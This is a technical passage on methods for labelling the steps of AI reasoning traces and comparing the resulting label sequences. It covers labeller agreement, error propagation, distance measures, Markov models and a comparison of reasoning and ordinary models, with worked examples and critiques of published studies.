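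A dominant step type also makes kappa hard to compare between studies, because kappa depends on how common each type is as well as on how accurate the labeller is. For example, a labeller that correctly labels 95% of checks and 95% of other steps has a kappa of 0.90 against the true labels when half the steps are checks, but 0.76 when a tenth are.

The most common step type in ThinkARM's test is "implement", with 34% of the human labels and 38% of GPT-5's. Across all eight types, the agreement expected by chance is 20%, so the accuracy of 86.3% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Some studies use related measures. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

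### What the published figures measure

Researchers have tested several other label sets. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels traces that answer factual questions. It uses 15 step types, such as retrieval, comparison and backtracking, and allows one or two per step. The table lists its result with the others.

| Source | Who labelled | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ThinkARM) | GPT-5 against human labels | 7,067 sentences (as stated), 8 types | 86.3%, kappa 0.83 |
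| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | Two people per trace | 1,657 steps, 8 types | alpha 0.89 |
| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | Gemini models against human labels | 31 traces | F1 0.87 for step types, 0.65 for links between steps |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | Five runs of GPT-4o-mini | 1,000 steps, 13 types | kappa 0.78 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini against three other models | The same 1,000 steps | kappa 0.39 to 0.60 |
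| Wang and colleagues | Two people | 775 steps, 15 types | kappa 0.51 strict, 0.83 lenient |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | Three people per span | 84 spans, 8 types | kappa 0.67 |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | GPT-5 against the human majority | The same 84 spans | 76%, kappa 0.72 |

Ranking the label sets by these numbers would be a mistake. In *ReasoningFlow*, four of the authors, who knew the scheme well, did the labelling. One of them had already cut the traces into steps, so the alpha of 0.89 includes no disagreement about step boundaries. The labellers for MR-ALIGN were two doctoral students who work on computer vision and robotics, and they chose from almost twice as many types.

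Wang and colleagues also report two very different kappas for the same labels. The strict kappa counts a match only when both students chose exactly the same type or pair of types. The lenient kappa counts a match whenever one student's choice contains the other's, so "retrieval" matches "retrieval and comparison". The lenient rule favours anyone who usually assigns a single type, as one of the students did. The lenient kappa is probably a little too high, because both kappas imply a chance agreement of about 1%, and a looser rule must produce more matches by chance.

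Changing the number of types can also move raw agreement and kappa in opposite directions. For their full dataset, Wang and colleagues combined labels from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat and used GPT-5 to settle conflicts. Under the strict rule, the combined labels matched DeepSeek-Chat's own on 36% of steps. Grouping the 15 types into four broad ones raised the match to 48%, but kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.29 because labels match by chance more often with four types.

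*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* tests GPT-5 on only 84 spans. GPT-5 matched the human majority label on 64 of them, and with so few spans the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 85%. Its kappa with the majority label is higher than the kappa among the human labellers. This doesn't show that GPT-5 labels better than a person, because a majority vote removes many individual errors and is therefore easier to match than one person's labels.

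Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable labeller. Its self-agreement of 0.78 shows only that it tends to repeat its labels, and a labeller that made the same mistake every time would score 1. Its agreement with other models was highest for GPT-4o (0.60) and lower for Llama-3.3-70B (0.46) and Mixtral-8x22B (0.39). They attribute the lower figures to Llama and Mixtral being weaker models. That may be right, but kappa can't show which of two disagreeing labellers is wrong.

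Links between steps are much harder to label automatically than the steps themselves, judging by *ReasoningFlow*'s F1 scores. One reason is that a link's type depends on the types of the steps it joins. For example, one human labeller read a sentence ending "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning, while the other read it as planning. A calculation that follows it is then either an inference from the sentence or the execution of a plan, so disagreement about the step leads to disagreement about the link.

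Lee and colleagues also checked 30 automatically labelled traces by editing the models' output. F1 for links was 0.87 against these edited versions, instead of 0.65. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of traces. But people also tend to keep a plausible label they are shown, so labelling from scratch provides a more demanding test.

### Definitions rewritten until models agree

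For DRIFTLENS, Fang and colleagues started from an existing classification of values and used agreement between models to revise its definitions over 78 rounds. In each round, three models labelled a sample of 100 traces. If two of them agreed on fewer than 70% of the labels, a language model read the disputed steps and rewrote the definitions to remove the overlap. This model was instructed to use distinctive keywords and make the criteria as quantifiable as possible.

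Revising the definitions raised agreement between pairs of models from 34–48% to 75–80%, so vague definitions had clearly been part of the problem. (The main text gives an average of over 83%, which doesn't fit the paper's table of pairwise results.) But the revision process favoured any wording that made the models agree, whether or not it captured the values better.

The final definition of practical values is an example of this risk. A step must prescribe at least two concrete actions and contain either a sequence word such as "then", a time limit or a list of resources. It must not mention harm, feelings or social norms. The advice "Write Anna a letter, then call her before Sunday" fits this definition, though it may be meant to repair a friendship. Three models could all apply the rule correctly and still miss the value behind the advice.

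Labellers can agree perfectly on labels that have nothing to do with reasoning, for example by sorting steps by their first letter. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may misread a step in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence that a rule is easy to apply, but checking whether the rule picks out the right steps requires human labels or some other outside test.

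Fang and colleagues ran two further checks. In one, they replaced the definitions with versions they describe as semantically equivalent, and the models reproduced 80% to 89% of their earlier labels. But the replacements printed in the appendix have quite different meanings. The original definition of social values was about conduct between people and the welfare of groups, while the replacement is about advice that adapts to circumstances. Practical values were originally about carrying out tasks, but the replacement is about judging what is right or wrong. If the models were given these replacements, they must have relied mostly on the category names or on other parts of the prompt. The appendix may contain the wrong versions, but as reported, the test gives only weak support for the definitions.

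In the other check, one author reviewed 100 labels, accepted 95, rejected two and found three ambiguous. The author saw each label and its definition before judging it, so the 95% is open to the same doubt as the edited traces in *ReasoningFlow*. It also can't be compared with agreement between people who label independently.

For the main experiments, Fang and colleagues used only Qwen3-235B to label steps because it was the most consistent with itself. Even so, about 9% of its labels changed when it labelled the same answers again. Part of any measured difference between two traces can therefore come from inconsistent labelling.

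### How labelling errors spread

Labelling errors affect the order of steps more than their counts. A transition is correct only if both of its labels are correct. With 86% accuracy and independent errors, this holds for 0.86² ≈ 74% of adjacent pairs. A five-step sequence such as R P C K A would be entirely correct only 47% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, since labellers like ThinkARM's are given their own previous labels, so one mistake may lead to another. Clustering raises the share of correct pairs, but to no more than 86%.

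An error inside a long run is especially misleading because it adds two changes of activity that never happened. If the labeller mistakes the middle step of C C C C C for a check, the sequence becomes C C K C C, and merging turns it into C K C instead of C. Noisy labels can therefore make a model seem to switch activities more often than it does.

Wang and colleagues argue that labelling errors mostly average out when a researcher pools many traces. They estimated transition matrices from three sets of automatic labels, which matched exactly on only 28% to 40% of steps, yet the matrices differed by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points per entry. With 15 types, the average entry is only 6.7%, so these differences are 15% to 20% of an average entry. The matrices should be good enough to identify the most common transitions, but I would distrust a small change in one of the rarer ones.

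Averaging removes only random errors. Let *s* be the share of true checks that the labeller finds, *f* the share of other steps that it wrongly labels as checks, and *p* the true share of checks. The observed share is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *s* and *f* are the same in both conditions, labelling errors shrink real differences but don't create false ones. With *s* = 80% and *f* = 2%, true shares of 10% and 20% are measured as 9.8% and 17.6%.

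The more serious problem arises when the labeller finds checks more easily in one condition than in the other. In this example, each condition has 1,000 steps, and exactly 10% of them are checks:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| True checks | 100 | 100 |
| True checks found | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Other steps labelled as checks | 18 (2% of 900) | 18 (2% of 900) |
| Observed checks | 108 (10.8%) | 88 (8.8%) |

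The model checks its work equally often in both conditions, but the labels show a drop of two percentage points. Collecting more traces only makes this false result look more certain. With 10,000 independent steps per condition, the gap would be nearly five standard errors.

This could easily happen if a prompt or a round of training made a model word its checks more briefly, as the better of the two Countdown models did late in training. Accuracy does vary between groups. In ThinkARM's test, GPT-5's labels matched the human labels on 89.3% of sentences from ordinary chat models and 86.0% of those from reasoning models, and the study then compares these two groups.

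### Preventing false differences

The labeller should not know which condition a trace comes from. Researchers can remove the model's name and the changed part of the prompt, then mix the traces in random order. Hiding the condition is harder when the trace itself reveals it, as when a model in DRIFTLENS mentions the personal detail that the researchers added. They could replace such mentions with a neutral placeholder, but this might remove something the label depends on. Hiding the condition prevents the labeller's expectations from affecting the labels, but it doesn't make terse checks easier to recognise.

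To find that kind of error, people need to label a sample of steps from each condition without seeing the automatic labels. The sample has to be fairly large if a step type is rare. In the example above, only about 30 of every 300 steps would be checks. With 300 steps per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two detection rates would be about 10 percentage points, so the gap between 90% and 70% would be barely detectable. With 1,000 steps per condition, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points.

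Using a second automatic labeller is a much cheaper way to test the labels. *STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on shortened traces and examined how the mix of exploration, checking and backtracking changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled the same traces with the same instructions, and the findings were consistent across both sets of labels. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one labeller, though both models could have missed the same terse checks.

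If the hand-labelled samples are large enough, a researcher can also correct the observed shares. Solving the equation above for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The corrected value is (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 10% for condition A and (0.088 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 10% for condition B, so the false difference disappears. With more than two types, the same correction uses the whole error table and requires solving one equation per type.

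Each condition needs its own error table. If the researcher pooled the two samples and used the average detection rate of 80% for both, the corrected shares would be 11.3% and 8.7%, and the false gap would grow from 2.0 to 2.6 points. The detection rates are also estimates, so their uncertainty has to carry over into the corrected shares.

Correcting the shares does not correct the transitions, because those depend on how errors are distributed across neighbouring steps. The method also assumes the human labels are correct. When two people agree on the labels for only half the steps, as in the strict comparison by Wang and colleagues, the corrected shares depend on whose labels the researcher used.

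## Measuring how far two label sequences differ

Once each trace is a sequence of labels, a researcher has to decide which differences between sequences should count. Two traces can contain the same activities in a different order, or in the same order with more repetition, and most measures miss at least one of these differences. Readers can easily check this by hand with three short invented sequences that use ThinkARM's labels.

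| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | read | read |
| 2 | plan | plan | plan |
| 3 | implement | implement | implement |
| 4 | implement | verify | verify |
| 5 | verify | implement | answer |
| 6 | answer | answer | |

B is A with its fourth and fifth labels swapped, so the model checks its work halfway through the calculation instead of at the end. C is A without the repeated label.

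### Shares of each step type

The coarsest summary is the share of each type, *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*n*, where *n*ₖ is the number of steps of type *k* and *n* is the total number of steps. Li and colleagues count tokens instead of steps, which gives long steps more weight.

The Jensen–Shannon distance turns two sets of shares, *p* and *q*, into one number. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ),

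which measures how poorly the shares *m* describe a sequence whose true shares are *p*. Comparing *p* with *q* directly in this way gives a different result from comparing *q* with *p*, and the result is infinite if one sequence lacks a type that the other has. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each sequence with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*).

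The distance is the square root of this divergence. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sequences have no type in common.

A and B contain the same six labels, so their distance is 0. In A, implement has a share of 2/6 and the other four types have 1/6 each, while in C all five types have 1/5. The average share is 4/15 for implement and 11/60 for each of the others. The two KL terms are 0.0156 and 0.0174, with a mean of 0.0165. The distance between A and C is the square root of that mean, about 0.13.

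Shares ignore order completely. A trace would keep the same shares if someone shuffled its steps at random.

### Shares by position

To see when each activity happens, Li and colleagues divide every response into 25 bins with equal numbers of tokens. They count the tokens of type *k* in bin *b*, written *f*ₖ,ᵦ, and divide by the type's total in that response:

*f̃*ₖ,ᵦ = *f*ₖ,ᵦ / Σ *f*ₖ,ᵦ′, summed over all bins *b*′.

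The result for verify shows what fraction of a response's checking falls in each successive 4% of the text. With three bins and steps of equal length, this measure detects the swap because all of A's implementation falls in the middle third, while B's is split between the middle and last thirds.

Dividing by the type's total removes information about how much of each activity a response contains. A response with one check near the end gets the same verify profile as a response with forty checks there, and both count equally in the average. A response with no checks has no verify profile. Position is also relative, so the tenth sentence is halfway through a 20-sentence response but in the first bin of a 300-sentence one.

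An average profile may not resemble any single trace. If half the traces contain hesitation only at the start and the other half only at the end, the average is U-shaped though no trace is. Li and colleagues report a U-shaped profile for the monitor label, but that curve alone can't show whether individual traces have the same shape.

### Transitions between neighbouring steps

A transition matrix records what tends to come next. If *N*ₐᵦ is the number of times type *b* directly follows type *a*, then

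*P*ₐᵦ = *N*ₐᵦ / Σ *N*ₐ꜀, summed over all types *c*.

In A, implement leads once to implement and once to verify, so each transition has a probability of 50%. In B, implement leads once to verify and once to answer. In C, it always leads to verify. The three sequences therefore have different matrices, though merging repeated labels would make A and C identical.

One can compare two matrices cell by cell or apply the Jensen–Shannon formula to the shares of adjacent label pairs. A and B each contain five pairs and have three in common, which gives a distance of √0.4 ≈ 0.63, whereas the same formula gave 0 for single labels.

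Yin and colleagues reduce a whole matrix to its transition entropy,

*H*(*P*) = Σₐ *π*ₐ (−Σᵦ *P*ₐᵦ log₂ *P*ₐᵦ).

The part in brackets measures how uncertain the next activity is after type *a*. The weight *π*ₐ is the long-run share of type *a* in a sequence that follows the matrix. DeepSeek-R1's merged traces for predicting program output had an entropy of 1.69 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely activities. Entropy doesn't depend on which activities are likely, so two models with opposite patterns can have the same value.

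The matrix itself has a limit that more data cannot remove. Consider these two sequences:

- plan, implement, plan, explore, plan
- plan, explore, plan, implement, plan

Each sequence contains the transitions plan to implement, implement to plan, plan to explore and explore to plan exactly once, and their shares, transition matrices and entropies are identical. But the model implements a plan before exploring alternatives in the first sequence, and explores first in the second. This can happen whenever a trace keeps returning to the same type, because swapping the loops between returns doesn't change any count.

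### Short patterns

Runs of three labels do distinguish the two sequences. "Implement, plan, explore" occurs only in the first, and "explore, plan, implement" only in the second. But eight step types allow 512 such patterns, or 392 after merging adjacent repeats, so researchers need a way to find the informative ones.

Li and colleagues rank patterns by mutual information, which measures how much the presence of a pattern reveals about where a trace came from:

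*I*(*X*; *G*) = Σₓ Σ_g *p*(*x*, *g*) log [*p*(*x*, *g*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*g*))].

Here *X* is 1 if the trace contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and *G* is the group, such as the type of model. Suppose a pattern occurs in 80 of 100 traces from one model and 20 of 100 from another. Its mutual information with the group is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for two groups of equal size. The score would be the same if the two models' counts were swapped, so Li and colleagues use conditional probabilities to find out which group a pattern is associated with.

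Yin and colleagues use a simpler quantity called support, the share of traces that contain a pattern. They look for patterns whose support differs between groups and test representative differences with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the pattern were equally common in both groups. They also correct for the number of tests. Without a correction, testing 392 patterns at the 5% level would produce about 20 false discoveries if the groups did not differ.

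Yin and colleagues also search for ordered paths that allow other steps in between. With gaps allowed, both A and B contain *plan, verify, answer*, but only B contains *implement, verify, implement* as consecutive steps. Paths with gaps show the overall order of a solution, while patterns without gaps show which steps directly follow one another. Support and this form of mutual information both treat a pattern that occurs once in a trace the same as one that occurs fifty times.

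### Markov models with a longer memory

A transition matrix is a first-order Markov model, in which the next label depends only on the current one. A model of order *m* uses the last *m* labels:

*p*(*ℓ*ₜ | *ℓ*ₜ₋ₘ, …, *ℓ*ₜ₋₁) = (times this context leads to *ℓ*ₜ) / (times this context leads to any label).

A second-order model can tell the two loop sequences apart, because it distinguishes a plan that follows implementation from a plan that follows exploration.

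*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fitted such models to traces from four small reasoning models on mathematics, science and general questions. It used four step types: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, and final answer. In the first-order model, a final-answer step is followed by another with a probability of 0.47. In the second-order model, that probability is 0.32 if the step before the final-answer step was analysis, and 0.77 if it was also a final-answer step.

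Longer memory requires many more probabilities. With four types, a first-order model has 12 free probabilities and a second-order model has 48. With eight types, the numbers are 56 and 448. The Bayesian information criterion weighs this cost against the better fit:

BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of free probabilities, *N* is the number of observations and *L* is the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower values are better. Chang and colleagues found that the second-order model had the lowest BIC for every combination of model and benchmark except one.

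Mixing different kinds of traces can produce this pattern even if no individual trace has a two-step memory. Suppose an answer step leads to another with probability 0.9 in half the traces and 0.1 in the other half, whatever came before. In the combined data, a run of two answers will usually come from the first half, so a third answer will look more likely after two than after one. Chang and colleagues averaged their figures across models and benchmarks, but traces from a single model on a single benchmark can still differ in this way.

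### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine consists of states and labelled arrows between them. It can replay a sequence if each label in turn matches an arrow out of the current state. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built such machines from AI agents' actions, such as searching for or editing a file, rather than from written reasoning. The method also works on step types.

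They first put all the sequences into a prefix tree, where sequences share a branch until they differ. They then merge all points that the same action leads to, which leaves one state per action plus a start state. Finally, they drop any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Merging discards everything except the last label, so the machine's arrows correspond to the non-zero cells of a transition matrix, apart from the start and the dropped transitions. If no transitions were dropped, a machine built from either loop sequence would replay the other perfectly.

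Replay fitness is *k*/*T*, where *T* is the length of the sequence and *k* is the number of labels the machine can process. Without the final filter, a machine built from A replays all of C, but it fails on B because it has no arrow from verify to implement. A machine built from C fails on A at the repeated implement. Unlike a distance, fitness therefore depends on which of the two sequences the machine is built from.

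Fitness also does not account for how often each transition occurs. Cho and colleagues built a single machine from the traces of four models on one set of customer-service tasks, and found that it replayed the models' traces with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the agents' behaviour more than the model does. But a machine built from all four models' traces would contain nearly all of their transitions even if the models behaved quite differently.

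Fitness is probably even less informative for written reasoning. In the PRISM data, all 16 possible transitions occur, and the rarest has a probability of 3.8%. A machine that allows all of them would accept the steps in almost any order.

Cross-entropy uses the frequencies as well:

CE = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log₂ *P̂*(*ℓ*ₜ | *q*ₜ),

where *q*ₜ is the machine's state before label *ℓ*ₜ. It is the average surprise per step, and it is low when a trace follows the habits of the group that supplied the probabilities. With one set of probabilities from successful traces and another from failed ones, a researcher can compare the two cross-entropies of a new trace to see which group it resembles more.

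### Aligning two whole sequences

Edit distance and dynamic time warping compare two sequences label by label. Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be 0 if label *i* of the first sequence equals label *j* of the second, and 1 otherwise. Both methods fill in a table of distances between increasingly long prefixes of the two sequences.

Edit distance: *D*(*i*, *j*) = min{*D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c*(*i*, *j*)}

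Warping: *W*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*i*, *j*) + min{*W*(*i*−1, *j*), *W*(*i*, *j*−1), *W*(*i*−1, *j*−1)}

Edit distance always adds 1 to the total for an extra label, whereas warping can match the extra label to the same label in the other sequence as its neighbour, and adds to the total only if the matched labels differ. Fang and colleagues divide both totals by the length of the longer sequence, so that the scores lie between 0 and 1.

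Turning A into B takes at least two edits, because the sequences have the same length and differ in two places. Substituting the fourth and fifth labels is enough, so the normalised edit distance is 2/6. In the warping alignment, both of A's implement steps match B's first one, and the two verify steps match each other. B's second implement must then be aligned with A's verify or answer, which adds 1 to the total mismatch, so the warping score is 1/6.

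Turning A into C takes one deletion, so the normalised edit distance is 1/6. The warping score is 0, because both of A's implement steps can match the single one in C. In general, the warping score is 0 exactly when two sequences become identical after merging, and it never exceeds the normalised edit distance.

Warping doesn't always ignore repetition, though. The sequences "read, verify, answer" and "read, implement, answer" have a warping score of 1/3. If the second model spreads its implementation over four steps, the score rises to 4/6, because none of the four steps has a matching label in the first sequence. Cutting a trace into smaller steps can therefore change the warping score, and first merging consecutive steps with the same label prevents this. The score also counts replaced labels, the only difference between the original two sequences, so it measures more than the "structural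 reordering" that Fang and colleagues describe.

Both methods can use graded penalties for mismatched labels. Automatic labellers often confuse analyse with implement, so that mismatch could carry a smaller penalty than one between read and answer. Fang and colleagues mention penalties based on embeddings of the labels, but use 0 and 1 in their main experiments. Graded penalties may reduce the effect of labelling errors, but the researcher then has to justify each one.

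In *SOCIAL GENOME*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a similarity score based on edit distance to compare models' reasoning with people's. People and models watched videos of social situations, answered questions and listed their evidence, and each step had a label such as visual, verbal or external knowledge. The most similar model scored 0.53, where 1 means the same sequence as the human trace. Mathur and colleagues call this far below the maximum, but the benchmark has only one human trace per question, so it doesn't show how closely two people would match.

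A perfect match between label sequences does not show that the steps are correct. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) rewarded small models during training for following the structure of a reference trace, but only when the answer was correct or the model had used its calculator well enough. Without this condition, the reward could reinforce steps that look right but contain a wrong calculation.

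### A combined score and the results side by side

In DRIFTLENS, Fang and colleagues combine order and shares in one score:

*d*(*S*, *S*′) = ½ · ED(*S*, *S*′)/max(*n*, *n*′) + ½ · JS(*S*, *S*′).

The table gives the results for the examples so far. ED is the edit distance, JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the shares, and *n* and *n*′ are the lengths.

| Measure | A and B (labels swapped) | A and C (repeat removed) | The two loop sequences |
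|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon distance, single labels | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, adjacent pairs | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normalised edit distance | 2/6 | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Warping score | 1/6 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Combined score | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The combined score is nearly the same for A and B as for A and C, although one pair differs in order and the other in repetition. A reader who sees only 0.17 and 0.15 can't tell how the pairs differ, so it is better to report the two halves as well. The equal weights are also a choice, and other weights could reverse the ranking of the first two pairs.

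Fang and colleagues ranked 14 prompt conditions by warping and again by the combined score to test whether the two agree. The rank correlations were 0.985 for one model and 0.937 for another, so their main comparison hardly depends on which score they use. But the rankings use averages over many questions, and the two scores can still differ on a single pair of traces, as they do for A and C.

### Length

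Differences in length affect nearly all of these measures. Unlike warping, edit distance has a minimum set by the difference in length, because converting a sequence of length *n* into one of length *n*′ takes at least |*n* − *n*′| insertions or deletions. A 20-step trace and a 200-step trace therefore have a normalised edit distance of at least 0.9, whatever their labels. If steps were similar in length in both models, the average responses of GPT-4o (690 tokens) and DeepSeek-R1 (9,250 tokens) would have a distance of at least 0.93.

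Shares measure what proportion of the text each step type takes up, but not how long the text is. In Li and colleagues' data, verification takes up 4.8% of GPT-4o's text and 10.2% of DeepSeek-R1's, about twice the share. In tokens, GPT-4o averages 33 on verification and DeepSeek-R1 averages 940, about 28 times as many.

Longer traces also have more chances to contain any given pattern. If a pattern has a 1% chance of starting at each step, it will occur in about 18% of 20-step traces and 95% of 300-step traces, even though the step-by-step behaviour is the same. With equal numbers of short and long traces, the mutual information between the pattern's presence and trace length would be about 0.5 bits. The top pattern in Li and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with ordinary models scores 0.25, so length alone could produce a score of that size. Counting occurrences per 100 steps,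 or comparing stretches of equal length, would help rule this out.

Yin and colleagues face a milder version of the problem, because the traces they judged invalid were longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the merged sequences averaged 14.9 steps for invalid traces and 11.8 for valid ones. Length could therefore partly explain why some patterns are more common in invalid traces, but not why others are more common in valid ones.

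Short traces differ more by chance than long ones. If eight step types were equally likely and steps were independent, the Jensen–Shannon distance between two 20-step traces would average about 0.35, compared with about 0.09 for two 300-step traces. A group of short traces can therefore look more varied than a group of long ones even when the underlying behaviour is the same.

### Sparse cells

An 8-by-8 transition matrix has 64 cells, and a 20-step trace has only 19 transitions, so at least 45 cells are empty. Even with many traces, the rows for rare types remain unreliable, because the standard error of a cell is roughly √(*P*ₐᵦ(1 − *P*ₐᵦ)/*n*ₐ), where *n*ₐ is the number of visits to row *a*. If monitor occurs four times and leads to analyse three times, the estimate is 75%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

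An empty cell causes a further problem for cross-entropy, because a transition with an estimated probability of 0 is infinitely surprising. Cho and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to every count. With eight types, the formula becomes

*P̂*ₐᵦ = (*N*ₐᵦ + 1)/(*n*ₐ + 8).

Smoothing lowers the estimate for monitor to analyse from 75% to 33% and gives each transition that never occurred 8%. This makes the calculation possible, but in a row with so few observations the result depends more on the added counts than on the data. If the row matters, collecting more traces or merging rare types works better.

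Sparse cells are also a risk when researchers use the whole matrix for prediction. Li and colleagues predicted correctness from 500 traces, using all 64 transition frequencies along with other features. They added a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, which limits overfitting. But when two transitions usually occur together, such a penalty may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, so a zero weight doesn't show that a transition is irrelevant.

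### Pooling long traces with short ones

Suppose one trace has 10 steps, five of them checks, and another has 90 steps, nine of them checks. Pooling the steps gives a 14% share of checks, while averaging the two traces' shares, 50% and 10%, gives 30%. The first figure is the chance that a step picked at random from the pool is a check, and the second is the expected share of checks in a trace picked at random, so a study should state which one it reports.

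The choice matters most when trace length is related to the outcome. In Chang and colleagues' data, correct traces averaged 149 steps and incorrect ones 265. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the incorrect traces would supply 64% of the steps. A model that makes more mistakes than another could then appear to reason differently overall, even if the two models' correct traces looked the same and so did their incorrect ones.

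Averaging a separate transition matrix for each trace gives every trace equal weight, but it leaves even fewer counts in sparse cells, and the row for any step type absent from a trace is undefined. A compromise is to divide each trace's counts by its number of transitions before pooling them. Comparing correct and incorrect traces separately is also sensible.

### Treating steps as independent

Steps from the same trace resemble each other. A trace that has gone wrong may contain dozens of checks, and an easy problem may need none. If *ρ* is the correlation between steps in the same trace and each trace has *n* steps, the variance of an average share is larger than for independent steps by a factor of

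1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

With 100 traces of 100 steps each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 10,000 steps then carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the one calculated by treating all the steps as independent.

Several traces that answer the same question are related too. To account for this, Fang and colleagues draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the results for each chosen question together, and recalculate the effect. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the spread of the recalculated effects to get a confidence interval. They also fit a statistical model in which each question has its own baseline. When each question has several traces and each trace has many steps, the question is usually the right unit to resample.

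### From question to measure

| Question | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does one model spend more of its trace on checking? | Share of verify, or Jensen–Shannon distance for all types together | Report the amount of text as well as the share |
| Does checking come earlier or later? | Shares by position | Look at individual traces as well as the average |
| What does a model usually do after exploring? | Transition matrix | Give the number of visits to each row |
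| Which local habits distinguish two groups? | Short patterns ranked by mutual information or support | Adjust for length and for the number of patterns tested |
| Does the next step depend on more than the current one? | Higher-order Markov model, chosen by BIC | Check whether different kinds of traces are mixed together |
| Does a new trace follow a group's habits? | Cross-entropy, or replay fitness if many transitions never occur | Smooth empty cells and test on new traces |
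| Did two answers to one question follow the same steps, counting repetition? | Normalised edit distance | Expect high scores when lengths differ greatly |
| Did they follow the same steps, ignoring repetition? | Warping score on merged sequences | Remember that merging discards the length of each run |
| Did the order and the mix of activities both change? | Edit distance and Jensen–Shannon distance | Report them separately as well as combined |

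## Comparing models, tasks, and right and wrong answers

Most published comparisons are observational. Researchers collect traces, label them and look for differences between models, between tasks, or between right and wrong answers. A real difference may still be due to something other than the factor being compared, because the groups usually differ in more than one way.

### The usual course of a trace

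Li and colleagues describe a three-phase "heartbeat" in ThinkARM's reasoning traces for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Reading drops sharply after the opening, while analysis, planning and exploration decline more slowly. Implementation peaks in the middle. Verification rises steadily, monitoring increases again near the end, and the answer appears in the final part.

Part of this order follows from the definitions, since a model can't check a result before it has one. But a similar order appears with a different set of labels. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used the levels of Bloom's taxonomy to label traces from seven reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. Remembering and understanding mostly fade within the first fifth of a trace, applying dominates the middle, and evaluating becomes more common towards the end. They note that this mirrors Bloom's hierarchy, but the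 match is loose, because analysing ranks above applying but peaks before it.

Phi-4-Reasoning, a model from Microsoft, is an exception. Remembering makes up 28% of its steps, more than double the share in most of the other models, and rises to about 55% at the end of the trace. In the traces that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues inspected, the model kept restating its answer and the required format instead of stopping. They suspected that the detailed instructions its developers recommend were the cause, but removing these lowered the share only from 28.4% to 27.6%. The same model looks quite ordinary in ThinkARM's data, so whether a model stands out depends partly on the labels and problems used.

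### Reasoning models and ordinary models

ThinkARM's clearest result is the contrast between models that write a long trace and models that answer directly. The seven reasoning models with visible traces spent 34% to 38% of their text on implementation, 9% to 14% on exploration and 9% to 12% on verification. The five ordinary models spent 41% to 66% on implementation, at most 3% on exploration and at most 5% on verification. (Three further models hide their traces, and the mix in their final answers resembles that of the ordinary models.)

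These groups also differ in size, developer and training data. Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with or without a long trace. The table shows its shares in both modes, along with those of DeepSeek-R1. The GSM8K rows come from a smaller test with 50 grade-school word problems.

| Model and problems | Read | Analyse | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor | Answer |
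|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 3% | 31% | 6% | 36% | 9% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 22% | 13% | 4% | 30% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B with trace, Omni-MATH | 3% | 26% | 8% | 37% | 12% | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B with trace, GSM8K | 7% | 6% | 5% | 16% | 4% | 56% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B direct, Omni-MATH | 7% | 13% | 7% | 66% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
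| Qwen3-32B direct, GSM8K | 22% | 2% | 23% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 13% |

On Omni-MATH, turning the trace on cuts the share of implementation from 66% to 37%, but the model doesn't calculate less. Implementation grows from about 1,700 tokens to 4,800, and its share falls because the rest of the text grows faster, from about 900 tokens to 8,200.

Li and colleagues also looked for short patterns that separate reasoning models from ordinary ones. The best two were explore followed by monitor and monitor followed by explore, with mutual information scores of 0.25 and 0.24. Both occur when a model suggests an idea, pauses with "Hmm", and suggests another. They conclude that reasoning models work in loops, while ordinary models mostly move forward towards implementation.

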